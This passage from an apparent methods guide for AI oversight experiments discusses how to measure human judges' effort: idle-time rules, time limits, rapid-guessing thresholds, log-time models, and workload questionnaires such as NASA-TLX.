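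Browsers can also report when a judge switches to another tab or window. These records catch some absences, but they miss a judge who is looking at a phone and wrongly count one who is taking notes in a second window as absent. Experimenters should therefore log when each apparent absence starts and ends, but not automatically subtract it from the judge's time.

Many researchers calculate active time, which is time on task with idle stretches removed by a stated rule. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PERSONAJUDGE* for 32 professional annotators who compared pairs of chatbot answers. The interface logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing and text selection, and the researchers removed every pause of more than 30 seconds to exclude breaks. The median judgement then took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 seconds for harmlessness. The published list of events does not include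 leaving the page, so a long pause could have been a break or time spent reading without touching the mouse.

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, put the average silent reading speed for adults reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a judge takes about 50 seconds to read a 200-word speech. If the speech fits on one screen and the judge doesn't touch the mouse, a rule that deletes pauses longer than thirty seconds removes all of that reading time.

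Suppose two judges each spend 240 seconds reading the same debate. One moves the mouse every few seconds, and the rule leaves all 240. The other has three motionless stretches of 50, 45 and 40 seconds, and the rule leaves only 105. The difference is entirely due to how they use a mouse. A gentler rule counts each pause up to the limit and discards only the excess:

active time = sum of min(pause, limit) over all pauses.

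With a 30-second limit, the second judge now gets 195 seconds. The limit also avoids an odd result of deleting long pauses, which is that a 29-second pause counts in full while a 31-second pause isn't counted at all.

Idle rules can also bias a comparison between protocols. A judge reading a finished debate has little reason to touch the keyboard or mouse, so an idle rule would remove more of their real work than it would for a judge who is constantly typing questions to a consultant in a chat window. Experimenters should keep the raw log, report time on task, and show active time under several limits, such as 30, 60 and 120 seconds. If changing the limit changes which protocol has the longer active time, the data don't support a conclusion about effort.

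An experimenter could ask a few judges what they were doing during long pauses. He et al. used a suitable procedure for another purpose. Their annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took around five minutes an item. The researchers warn that people may partly rationalise their decisions afterwards.

These explanations were more useful than the raw logs for predicting an annotator's harmlessness judgements. An AI model given examples of the annotator's earlier judgements predicted new ones with 48.9% accuracy. Adding the event logs to the examples lowered its accuracy to 45.7%, while adding the spoken explanations raised it to 50.5%. Simpler summaries of the logs might have done better, but even a detailed record of clicks clearly doesn't capture an annotator's thinking in detail.

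### What time limits do to the data

A judge who reaches a ten-minute limit might have needed eleven minutes or thirty. Suppose five judges would take 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 minutes without a limit, an average of ten. With a ten-minute limit, the recorded times are 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10, and the average falls to eight. The median stays at nine, because a limit doesn't change the median as long as fewer than half the judges reach it.

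If researchers set a time limit, they must also decide what verdict to record when a judge runs out of time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The students checked each case against seven legal requirements, some of them with an AI assistant that cited passages in the case files. They had ten minutes per case, and when time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied.

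This default was usually correct, because only 89 of the 1,428 requirement checks in each group involved a real defect. A student who let time run out on every check would have been right about 94% of the time while missing every defect. Unassisted students averaged about 88% accuracy and assisted students about 94%, so running out of time could raise a student's measured accuracy.

Worledge and colleagues don't report how many answers the website filled in. It was probably a minority, since unassisted students spent an average of about 49 seconds on each requirement, or just under six minutes on a case. But the limit was tight for anyone who wanted to be thorough: the research assistants who prepared the answer key averaged 14.1 minutes a case.

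The ten-minute limit also affects the study's finding that the assistant saved 26% of the time. If unassisted students reached the limit more often, the true saving was larger. Worledge and colleagues point out that if both groups always used the full ten minutes, the measured saving would be zero.

A better design records running out of time as a separate outcome, with no verdict filled in, and reports how often it happened under each protocol. Experimenters can analyze the times with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats a time capped at ten minutes as "at least ten minutes" instead of exactly ten.

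### Why long times are ambiguous

Davidson's experiment is good evidence that the time judges spend depends on the item. Each participant saw 15 pairs of posts and chose the one in each pair that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The posts shared a format, but Davidson randomly varied features such as the slurs they contained. When both posts contained the same slur, the most obvious clue didn't help, and people took 31% longer. When neither post contained a slur, people took 69% longer than when one contained a racist slur and the other contained none.

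Participants saw random pairs, so this extra time came from the items and not from differences in how careful people were. Participants may well have thought harder about the close pairs, but ranking them by average time would have made some look more diligent just because they happened to draw closer pairs. The choices had no correct answer, so the experiment varied how close each decision was, which is slightly different from varying how often judges get it wrong. In an oversight experiment, close decisions and frequent errors probably go together.

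Individual times were also very noisy. After Davidson adjusted for each person's usual speed and for practice, the main effects of everything he had varied in the posts explained only about 6.6% of the variation in single decision times. The rest includes the effects of attention, reading, distraction and combinations of features. Averages were far more reliable. For 28 combinations of slurs with nearly a thousand decisions each, a perfect predictor could have correlated with the average times at 0.99. Experimenters can therefore learn a lot about an item by averaging many judges' times, but a single time is very weak evidence of how much effort a judge made.

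Checking whether judges who take longer are more often right doesn't settle how to interpret the time they spend, because the relationship between time and accuracy depends on the task. In a 2014 study, *The Time on Task Effect in Reading and Problem Solving Is Moderated by Task Difficulty and Skill*, Frank Goldhammer and colleagues analysed computer-based tasks completed by 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany. People who spent more time were more likely to succeed at problem solving, especially on hard tasks, but less likely to succeed at reading, especially on easy tasks.

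The explanation was that problem solving rewards deliberate work, while reading is largely routine for a skilled person, so slow reading tends to be a sign of difficulty. The gain associated with spending more time on problem solving was smaller for more skilled people, and slow reading was a worse sign in skilled readers than in weak ones.

A debate judge has to read the text, which fluent readers do quickly, and then work out which debater's account fits the quotations, which takes deliberate thought. Depending on how much of each the task involves, slower judges could be more accurate, less accurate or equally accurate. Parrish and colleagues found that slower workers were no more accurate, but this does not show that effort made no difference.

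Some researchers look at how steady a judge's pace is instead of how long the judge takes. In an experiment described in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories and answered six questions about each pair. The students agreed with one another only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The paper attributes the disagreement to taste and not carelessness, partly because timing checks showed that each student kept a stable pace throughout, which suggested that they had "engaged substantively with the task".

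A stable pace makes it less likely that a student started carefully and gave up halfway, but it is poor evidence of engagement, because a student who skims every story also keeps a stable pace. A careful reader should slow down when two stories are hard to tell apart, so a pace that never changed would be slightly worrying.

The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories. A pair averaged about 1,070 words, so the student would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute even if answering the six questions took no time, and about 710 if each answer took three seconds. Brysbaert's average for fiction was 260 words a minute. The researchers kept this student because they were an English major and professional reader with a consistent pace, and because removing any one person barely changed the results.

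The last check, removing the fastest student, would not have caught someone who was guessing. Across all seven students, the newer "reasoning" models won 55.2% of the comparisons. If one student had flipped a coin every time, removing them would have changed that figure by about 0.9 percentage points on average. Removing the fastest student changed it by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the question. That student may have been an exceptional reader, and the disagreement may have been a matter of taste, but the steady pace and stable total are weak evidence for either explanation.

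### Rapid guessing

Very short times support firmer conclusions, because even the most able reader needs some minimum time to read. Most of the evidence comes from research on rapid guessing in educational testing. In *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?* (2019), Wise and Kuhfeld gave three reasons for treating rapid guesses differently from genuine attempts, all drawn from a computer-based test for American schoolchildren.

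First, accuracy rose sharply once pupils took at least the minimum time needed to read and respond. Second, pupils' accuracy on rapid guesses was almost unrelated to how well they did on the rest of the test. On ordinary answers, stronger pupils were right more often.

The third piece of evidence was that pupils who guessed favoured the middle options. Rapid guesses were right about a third of the time when the correct answer was option B, but about a seventh of the time when it was option D. Their accuracy is therefore near chance only when averaged across positions. A debate judge usually has two options but may still prefer whichever appears first, so experimenters need to put the correct answer first half the time.

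According to Wise and Kuhfeld, rapid guessing happens when a test taker quickly compares the effort an item seems to need with the effort they are willing and able to give, and finds that the item needs too much. Both amounts change during a test, so people often switch between guessing and working. People guess more on items with more reading, which is a concern for any comparison between a long protocol and a short one.

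Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, describes a rapid guess as a choice to momentarily opt out of being measured. He argues that very short times indicate disengagement whether or not the test has consequences for the person taking it. A bonus therefore may not eliminate rapid guessing. When a test is timed and important, people may guess because they are running out of time, and judges with a strict time limit might do the same.

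The accuracy of fast verdicts can be well above chance, because a judge who skips the debate may copy the AI's answer instead of guessing. Splitting the fast verdicts by whether the AI was right distinguishes copying from guessing. Judges who guess will score near 50% on both sets of items, while judges who copy will score near 100% where the AI was right and near zero where it was wrong.

### Setting a threshold

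To count rapid guesses, an experimenter needs a time threshold below which a response is treated as a guess. Welling and colleagues describe several ways to choose one, and J. Soland's 2023 training module for the NCME, an American association for educational measurement, covers others. The table gives the main methods and the problem each would have in an oversight experiment.

| Method | Where the threshold goes | Problem with judges |
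|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same few seconds for every item | Ignores how much there is to read |
| Visual inspection | The dip between a cluster of fast answers and a cluster of slow ones | Many items have no dip |
| Mixture model | Estimated from two overlapping distributions, one fast and one slow | Needs a lot of data and assumptions about the distributions |
| Accuracy-based | The time at which answers start to beat chance | Copying a good AI beats chance at any speed |
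| Normative | Based on each item's own times, with a ten-second maximum in one version | Ten seconds is far too short for a debate |

Welling and colleagues tested two of these approaches in a simulation, where they knew which answers were guesses. Engaged answers took 15 to 40 seconds on average, depending on the item, and guesses took about 3.5 seconds. A fixed threshold of five seconds identified at least 72% of the guesses in every condition. Separate thresholds for each kind of item, between about 5.5 and 13 seconds, identified at least 89%. Both methods correctly classified more than 98% of the engaged answers.

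Those are good results, but the simulated guesses were much faster than the simulated work. When Welling and colleagues applied the same calculation to real answers from 478 current and former university students, it failed to find clear thresholds for most items, so they inspected the graphs by eye and chose thresholds between five and ten seconds. Davidson's decision times had only one peak after he removed the most extreme times and adjusted for speed and practice, so there was no obvious dip to use as a threshold.

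The NCME module also warns that different methods often flag different answers, and suggests choosing a method based on how the results will be used. In oversight experiments, a low threshold makes sense when a flagged judge could lose pay, because it wrongly flags few people. A higher threshold makes sense for checking whether the main result holds without the doubtful verdicts.

### Response time effort and the model built on it

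Once there is a threshold for each item, it is easy to summarise a judge's record. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed an index called response time effort in 2005. It is the share of a person's answers that are at or above the threshold:

response time effort = answers not flagged as rapid / all answers.

A judge with 17 acceptable times out of 20 scores 0.85 on the index. Testers often treat anything at or below 0.90 as a problem, because research suggests that scores become considerably distorted when more than a tenth of the answers are rapid guesses. Under that rule, two fast verdicts out of 20 would label a judge disengaged. Many oversight judges give far fewer verdicts, and the usual cut-off would be very harsh for them, since one fast verdict out of six lowers the index to 0.83.

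Low effort can also show up as very long times, as Soland's module notes, and the index can't detect these. Someone who opens a debate, watches television for five minutes and clicks an answer has a perfect score. Response time effort is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of engaged verdicts, leaving aside judges who had a good reason to be fast.

The module lists four conditions for the index. It should be reliable, agree with other measures of effort, flag answers that are no better than chance, and be unrelated to ability. The last condition is doubtful, since abler test takers usually guess less. If that is because weaker test takers give up sooner, as satisficing theory predicts, the index could measure effort well and still correlate with ability.

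The effort-moderated model, mentioned earlier as the testers' version of the accuracy equation, uses the same thresholds. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that predict whether a person will answer an item correctly from the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The module gives this version:

P(correct) = S × [c + (1 − c) × L] + (1 − S) × g,

where L = e^(Da(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(Da(θ − b))).

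S is 1 if the time reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. L rises towards 1 as the person's ability, θ, increasingly exceeds the item's difficulty, b. The item's discrimination, a, controls how steeply L rises, and D is a scaling constant. The parameter c is the lowest success rate for someone who is trying, and g is the success rate for guessing.

For a question with two possible answers, c and g are both 0.5. If D × a is 1 and a judge's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, L is 0.73 and the chance of a correct verdict is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.87. If the judge answers too quickly, S becomes 0 and the chance falls to 0.50, regardless of ability.

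Analysts treat rapid guesses as missing answers when they estimate ability, because whether a guess was right reveals almost nothing about the person. In the simulation by Welling and colleagues, this worked much better than adjusting for each person's overall response time effort. In the hardest case, the true difference between two groups was one standard deviation, and the abler group guessed more. Making no correction for guessing produced an estimate of the difference that was 0.15 too small, and adjusting for each person's effort barely helped. Treating individual guesses as missing reduced the error to about 0.03.

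The model makes two assumptions that may not hold for judges. The first is that guesses occur at random. If judges mostly guess on questions they would have got wrong anyway, leaving out those answers overstates their ability. The second is that g equals chance. For a judge who copies the AI, g is 1 when the AI is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the model would need a separate term for copying.

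### A reading-speed floor for debates

A threshold of five or ten seconds may suit a short multiple-choice question, but it is almost useless for a long debate, where a judge could wait half a minute, read nothing and pass. It is better to base the threshold on the number of words. A 1,200-word debate takes three minutes to read at 400 words a minute, the limit Liu and colleagues used to exclude judges, and about five minutes at Brysbaert's average of 238.

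A judge who gives a verdict on a 1,200-word debate after two minutes would have had to read 600 words a minute, with no time left to decide. We can safely assume that this judge did not read the whole debate properly. Even at 400 words a minute, the judge would have covered only two thirds of it, and at the average reading speed only 40%.

A judge who takes nine minutes has spent about four minutes more than reading at the average rate requires. They might have compared quotations, or found an error and stopped to check it. They might also have lost track of which debater was defending which answer, read slowly because English is their second language, or taken a break. A reading-speed floor can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, and a judge who waits for four minutes without reading would still pass it.

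The word count used to set the minimum reading time should include only text that is new to the judge. If the page shows the whole debate again after each turn, counting everything on the screen would flag careful judges for not rereading speeches they had already read. A minimum based on 400 words a minute is lenient, since a judge who reads attentively at 200 words a minute can skip half the debate and still pass. But basing it on the average reading speed would flag many careful judges, because a large share of them read faster than average.

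### Comparing each time with what is normal

A nine-minute verdict means something different if the debate usually takes five minutes or if this judge is always slow. A log-time model accounts for both. Welling and colleagues use one to generate the times in their simulation:

log(time) = β(item) − τ(judge) + error.

The time intensity β is higher for items that take everyone longer, and τ is higher for judges who are generally quick. The model uses logarithms because times have a long upper tail and because differences in speed tend to be proportional. A judge who takes 20% longer than others on a short debate will probably take about 20% longer on a long one. Davidson used a similar model and added each item's position in the sequence, since people speed up with practice.

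Suppose the 1,200-word debate typically takes five minutes, and a judge who usually takes 20% longer than others spends nine. The model predicts six minutes for this judge, so nine is 1.5 times the predicted time, a difference of 0.41 in log time. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, the value Welling and colleagues chose for engaged answers, the judge is about 1.4 standard deviations above the prediction. Roughly one ordinary verdict in eleven would be at least that slow, so the nine minutes need no special explanation.

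Now suppose a judge who usually takes 20% less time than others finishes in two minutes. The model predicts four minutes for this verdict, so the difference in log time is −0.69, or 2.3 standard deviations. About one ordinary verdict in a hundred would be this fast relative to its prediction. That is worth a closer look, but a study with 1,000 verdicts would have about ten of these even if every judge worked normally.

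The calculation misses judges who never try. If someone skims every debate in two fifths of the usual time, the model's prediction for that judge drops to two minutes, and the skimming doesn't register as unusual. The argument from steady pacing has the same weakness. Experimenters therefore also need a reading-speed floor, which doesn't depend on the judge's own habits.

Comparisons between protocols have a similar problem. Debates and consultancies contain different text, so each protocol needs its own expected time for each question. But if most judges rush through the consultancies, the expected time for consultancies falls, and the rushed verdicts look normal. The model can identify an unusual verdict within a protocol, but it can't show that judges worked equally hard under both.

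The model also needs enough data to separate slow judges from slow items. Each judge has to see several items, and several judges have to see each item, preferably with random assignment. If the slowest readers get all the hardest debates, no analysis of the times can reliably separate the two causes.

### When skimming is enough

A fast judge may not have needed to read everything. In the question about the pilot who abandoned his ship, the first debater might produce a verified quotation in which the pilot admits making a bargain with the enemy. A judge who sees this can reasonably stop reading. The reading-speed floor would correctly flag the verdict as made without reading the whole debate, but that would not be evidence of carelessness.

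Good assistance should often reduce the time judges spend. The AI assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested made students about a quarter faster and also more accurate. The largest time savings, around 30%, came mostly on requirements where students otherwise had to search many pages for a specific fact. The saving was only 7% on a requirement that involved checking one narrow part of the file. Interpreting the shorter times as low effort would have mistaken the assistant's main benefit for a fault in its users.

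To prepare for this, experimenters can ask a few careful readers in a pilot to mark the point in each debate where they became confident of the answer. They can then base a second, lower floor on the number of words up to that point. A verdict reached in less time than the lower floor is much more suspicious than one between the two floors.

Researchers can also compare fast and slow verdicts on the same items, especially those where the AI was wrong, because a judge who copied the AI would get those wrong too. If the fast verdicts on those items are as accurate as the slow ones, and well above chance, the fast judges were probably reading selectively. If the fast verdicts mostly repeat the AI's mistakes while the slow ones don't, the fast judges were probably deferring to the AI.

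## Asking judges how hard they worked

Time records can't show whether a judge who sits still is thinking or daydreaming, but the judge usually knows, so experimenters can ask. But researchers designed most standard questionnaires to measure workload, so a high score can come from a demanding debate, a diligent judge or both.

### The NASA Task Load Index

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) introduced what is now the most widely used workload questionnaire. Hart and Staveland began with ten scales, which 247 people had filled in 3,461 times across 16 experiments with tasks ranging from memory tests to simulated flight, and cut the scales to six.

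| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering or searching the task took | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | Low to high |
| Performance | How well they think they did | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | Low to high |
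| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | Low to high |

The person marks a point on a line for each scale, and the researcher converts the marks to numbers, usually from 0 to 100. Good performance gets a low number, which confuses some people. Hart and Staveland scored it this way because they expected people who did well to have a lower workload.

To combine the ratings, the researcher shows the person all 15 possible pairs of scales and asks which member of each pair contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15:

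weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings, which is called Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. Some found the unweighted score more sensitive, some found it less sensitive, and some found no difference, so she concluded that "you can take your pick". Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, prefer the unweighted version because the pairwise comparisons limit even the most important scale to a third of the total weight, for no good reason.

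For measuring effort, both versions have a more serious problem. Suppose two judges give these ratings after the same debate:

| | Mental | Physical | Temporal | Performance | Effort | Frustration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge B | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Judges A and B both have an unweighted score of 40. Judge A found the debate demanding, worked hard at it and felt fairly satisfied afterwards. Judge B felt rushed and frustrated and reported little effort, as we might expect from someone who gave up.

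Weighting the scales helps only slightly. Suppose Judge A ranks them mental demand, effort, temporal demand, performance, frustration and physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is (450 + 360 + 90 + 40 + 10) / 15, or about 63. Judge B didn't try very hard, so effort contributed little to the workload and might reasonably rank fifth, behind frustration, mental demand, temporal demand and performance. Judge B's score is then about 55. With the same weights, rating effort at 90 instead of 20 would have raised that score by less than five points.

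Experimenters should therefore report the six scales separately, as at least 40 of the studies in Hart's review did. Judges should still answer all six questions, because Babaei and colleagues warn that dropping or rewording some of them creates a new, unvalidated questionnaire. They should answer even the question about physical demand, though *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that people may disregard it when they are only using a mouse and keyboard.

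### Shorter questions

Experimenters who mainly want to know about effort can ask judges about it directly. In 1992, Fred Paas published a one-item scale on which people rate the mental effort they invested, from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, students used the scale after each learning activity and test.

The Rating Scale Mental Effort, developed by Fred Zijlstra, also measures invested effort. People mark their effort on a vertical line from 0 to 150, with "tremendously effortful" at 115 and no label at the top. According to *Attentional Focus and Performance Anxiety*, a study of simulated race driving, the effects of a heavier workload take a while to appear on this scale, so researchers typically use it at the end of a work period.

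| Measure | What the judge answers | When | Cost to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLX ratings | Six questions about demands, effort and feelings | After each task or condition | Under a minute |
| TLX weights | Which of two scales mattered more, 15 times | Once for each type of task | Up to two minutes |
| Paas scale | How much mental effort they invested | After each task | A few seconds |
| Rating Scale Mental Effort | How much mental effort they invested | End of a work period | A few seconds |
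| Question about care | How carefully they did something specific | After each verdict | A few seconds |

The Paas and Zijlstra scales are worded better for oversight experiments than the TLX effort question, which begins "How hard did you have to work". A judge can take "have to" as a question about the debate, whereas "invest", the word used in the other two scales, refers more clearly to the judge's own choice.

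Researchers don't always respect the distinction, though. In *The effect of text and graphic cue-based action observation*, novice badminton players rated separately how much effort they had invested and how difficult the task was. The study then interpreted high invested effort as a sign that the task required more effort. *Effects of live and video simulation on clinical reasoning performance and reflection* supports a similar question by citing the correlation between its answers and task difficulty. That correlation is desirable in a measure of workload, but in a measure of effort it may mean that people are rating the task rather than their own effort.

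Questions about care come closest to measuring engagement, because they can name the material the judge was supposed to use. An experimenter might ask "How carefully did you compare the two debaters' quotations?" or, more concretely, "Did you read the second debater's reply?" Judges can more easily remember whether they read something than put a number on how hard they tried. Parrish and colleagues used this kind of question to discover that some of their workers had ignored the arguments.

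Asking for the six TLX ratings after each of 20 five-minute debates could add almost 20 minutes to a 100-minute session. That is long enough to bore judges into answering carelessly. A reasonable compromise is to ask two short questions after each verdict, one about invested effort and one about difficulty, and to give the full TLX once at the end of each protocol.

Judges should rate their effort before they learn whether they were right. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that failing at a task makes people perceive a higher workload, so a judge who has just seen "incorrect" may remember the debate as harder than it felt at the time.

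### Whether ratings separate effort from demand

The scales are fairly reliable, in that people give similar answers when they repeat a task. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) notes that the original TLX manual reported no reliability coefficient. But Hart and Staveland had people rate easy and hard versions of three tasks twice, four weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. *Attentional Focus and Performance Anxiety* reports reliabilities of 0.88 in the laboratory and 0.78 at work for the Rating Scale Mental Effort.

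A reliable effort rating can still measure something other than effort. When Hart and Staveland tested the final six scales on 13 tasks, ratings of effort and mental demand correlated at 0.76. Some correlation is expected, since people often work harder when a task demands more. But it also means that the effort rating adds little information to the demand rating.

One could try to isolate effort by subtracting each judge's mental demand rating from their effort rating. This works badly for individuals. If both ratings have a reliability of 0.83 and vary by similar amounts, the reliability of the difference is

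(0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29,

so most of the variation in the difference would be noise. Averages over many judges would be steadier. An experimenter could use them to check whether effort fell relative to demand under one protocol, but not to decide which judges to exclude.

Hart and Staveland knew that effort was harder to rate than demand. Ratings of a task's demands differ mainly because people perceive the task differently, while ratings of effort depend on both how hard people worked and how well they can observe themselves working. Hart and Staveland also noted that people facing extreme demands may satisfice by lowering their standards or refusing to try any harder. A judge who does this should rate demand high and effort low. Judge B's ratings lean that way, but the combined score hides the pattern.

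*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) gives an example of people apparently rating the situation instead of themselves. In a driving simulator, participants reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster, which should have taken more effort.

Matthews and colleagues also list correlations between TLX ratings and ten measures of performance on attention-demanding tasks. People who reported more effort did significantly better on the three vigilance tasks (correlations of 0.23 to 0.32), which required watching for rare signals for 12 to 36 minutes. Reported effort was not significantly related to the other seven measures, which covered memory, arithmetic, learning, surveillance and driving.

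This is weaker evidence against the effort scale than it may seem, because performance depends on more than effort. Vigilance tasks are easy to understand but tedious to keep doing, so effort probably matters more in them than skill does. Judging a debate takes skill as well as effort, so rated effort probably won't predict accuracy very well even if every judge answers honestly.

### Where time and rated effort part company

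Two 2026 studies by the same research team recorded time and TLX ratings while people did short tasks with or without an AI chatbot. The studies used similar tasks, such as adding numbers, summarising a passage or naming Olympic medallists. Both used a five-question TLX that omitted the physical demand question and had a scale from 1 to 7, and both excluded wrong and low-quality answers before comparing the groups.

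Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, recruited 1,237 people. They randomly assigned 836 of them to do tasks alone or with a chatbot, and asked the rest only to predict how long the tasks would take. Overall, completion times did not differ between these two groups, but average TLX ratings were 0.61 points lower with the chatbot. The chatbot made people significantly faster on only three of the 24 tasks but lowered their ratings on 15. Across the whole dataset, time and TLX ratings correlated at 0.26, so each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

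Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three more studies with 2,691 people. In one, 1,001 people were again randomly assigned to work alone or with AI, and each completed four tasks. The table gives the average results.

| | Alone | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds, not significant |
| TLX average (1 to 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62, significant |

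If the researchers had recorded only time, they would have concluded that AI made little difference to the work. This is partly because using the chatbot replaced thinking with typing and reading. People using it spent an average of 48.7 seconds on their prompts and 37.6 seconds on the response. They took about 35 seconds longer with AI than without it to name the colour made by mixing white and black.

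Answers to individual questions are more informative than the average. With AI, ratings of how hard people had to work fell by 0.95 points and mental demand by 0.94, while ratings for feeling rushed, unsuccessful or insecure fell by only 0.30 to 0.40. Averaging all five ratings therefore understated the drop in reported effort by more than a third.

But effort and mental demand fell by almost the same amount, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the AI left people with less to do or they chose to do less of what remained. In an oversight experiment, having less to do would be a benefit of the protocol, but choosing to do less of the remaining work would threaten it.

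The results also depended on who decided to use the AI. In another of the three studies, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who used it on a task reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99), and again the time taken did not differ significantly. Unlike in the randomised comparison, people may have turned to the chatbot when they were already struggling, which would make AI use look more effortful than it is.

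All of these tasks were simple and took less than five minutes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judging long debates. The gap between time and rated effort could well be larger there, since a judge has more time to wait, scroll or read without thinking.

### Measures that don't rely on the judge's word

Workload researchers have two main alternatives to questionnaires. One is to give people a secondary task and see how much attention they have to spare. In the version Matthews and colleagues describe, a beep sounds every four to eight seconds while the person works, and they press a button as quickly as possible. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the response should be. During a five-minute debate, a judge would hear about 50 beeps, enough for a reasonable average, which the experimenter could compare with the same judge's reaction time when doing nothing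 else.

This method has an advantage for measuring effort because a judge who skims a debate has attention to spare and should respond quickly, even if the debate is difficult. But slow responses are ambiguous, because a judge who is daydreaming may also miss the beep. Judges also choose how to divide their attention, and one who treats the button as a game may respond quickly but give the debate less attention.

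Interference also depends on which mental resources the two tasks share. Drivers find it easier to listen to directions than to read them, because reading competes with watching the road. A beep may interfere less with reading a debate than with listening to one, in which case reaction times from written and spoken protocols wouldn't be comparable. Fifty interruptions also make an argument much harder to follow, so it would be sensible to use beeps only with a small, separate group of judges and leave the main experiment undisturbed.

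The other alternative is to record bodily signs such as heart rate, sweating or blood flow in the brain. These measures often don't match ratings or one another. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which workload ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent. They also summarise four simulation studies in which harder tasks always raised the ratings but changed different bodily measures each time. Other studies have found better agreement, especially when researchers followed changes within the same person.

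*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (Russell, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared workload ratings with bodily measures during AI-assisted work. Twenty people did tasks in reading comprehension, event planning, poetry and personal reflection, each once with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and once without. They reported a lower workload with Copilot on the more objective tasks and on poetry, but not on personal reflection. Using Copilot made no detectable difference to brain activity, heart rate, heart rate variability or skin conductance.

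After exclusions, the study had usable brain readings from only 14 people and usable wristband readings from 14, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results therefore don't show that the participants only imagined the lighter workload.

Even two workload questionnaires can disagree. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people use an unfamiliar one-key typing method and then fill in both the Raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which covers 17 specific demands such as recognising faces or judging time. The overall scores correlated at only 0.23. Most of those demands have little to do with typing, which may explain some of the disagreement. Babaei and colleagues also found little evidence that either questionnaire could detect a doubling of the typing speed, but each participant had experienced only one of the two speeds and so had no other to compare it with.

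No measure here is good enough to serve as the standard for the others. When ratings and reaction times both suggest that judges worked less under one protocol, they are stronger evidence of a drop in effort together than either is alone. When they disagree, the experimenter should report both instead of averaging them.

### Reasons to doubt a judge's answer

The most obvious objection is that judges will exaggerate their effort. Few people like to admit that they didn't try, and a paid judge may fear losing money or future work. To reduce this fear, experimenters can promise full pay whatever the answer, on the same screen as the question, and keep that promise. They can also word the question so that a low answer sounds acceptable, for example by saying that some debates need only a quick read.

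This should reduce the fear about pay but not the wish to look conscientious. A low rating is therefore more believable than a high one, because the judge has little reason to invent it. If judges exaggerate equally under every protocol, their ratings can still be used to compare protocols, unless they all choose the top of the scale. If most answers are 8 or 9 out of 9, the experimenter learns very little about differences in effort.

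Memory is another problem. Hart and Staveland point out that people can report directly only on what is still in working memory, and have to reconstruct the rest. A judge who studied the opening speeches and skimmed the last three might give a rating based mostly on the skimming. Babaei and colleagues say a rating could reflect the hardest moment, the average level of effort or the total amount of work, and it seems to be some unknown mixture of the three. The total grows with the length of a debate, so a longer protocol could get higher effort ratings from judges who worked no harder at any moment.

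Judges forget less about how hard they worked if they are asked right after each verdict. In long debates, the experimenter could also ask a few judges after each turn to see whether their effort faded, although the questions might remind them to concentrate.

People also use the scale differently. In a review that Babaei and colleagues cite, two groups that had only waited had average TLX scores of 12.0 and 14.8, so people don't reliably rate even idleness at zero. The usual solution is to compare each judge's ratings across conditions. Suppose one judge rates the effort at 80 for debate and 70 for consultancy, and another rates it at 40 and 30. Both rate debate ten points higher. If the first had seen only debates and the second only consultancies, the ratings would have been 80 and 30, and debate would seem to require far more effort.

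When each judge can see only one protocol, all the judges can first rate the same practice item as an anchor. Hart and Staveland recommend reference tasks for this purpose and say they should resemble the real tasks. Matthews and colleagues note that researchers rarely correct workload ratings for individual baselines, although they routinely do so for heart rate.

The correction misses a judge who never tries, as it does with times. Ratings also depend on what came just before, so the order of protocols should vary between judges. The steps on a scale are probably unequal, so a drop from 80 to 70 may not represent the same change as a drop from 40 to 30. It is safer to report how many judges gave a lower rating under one protocol than to say that effort fell by some percentage.

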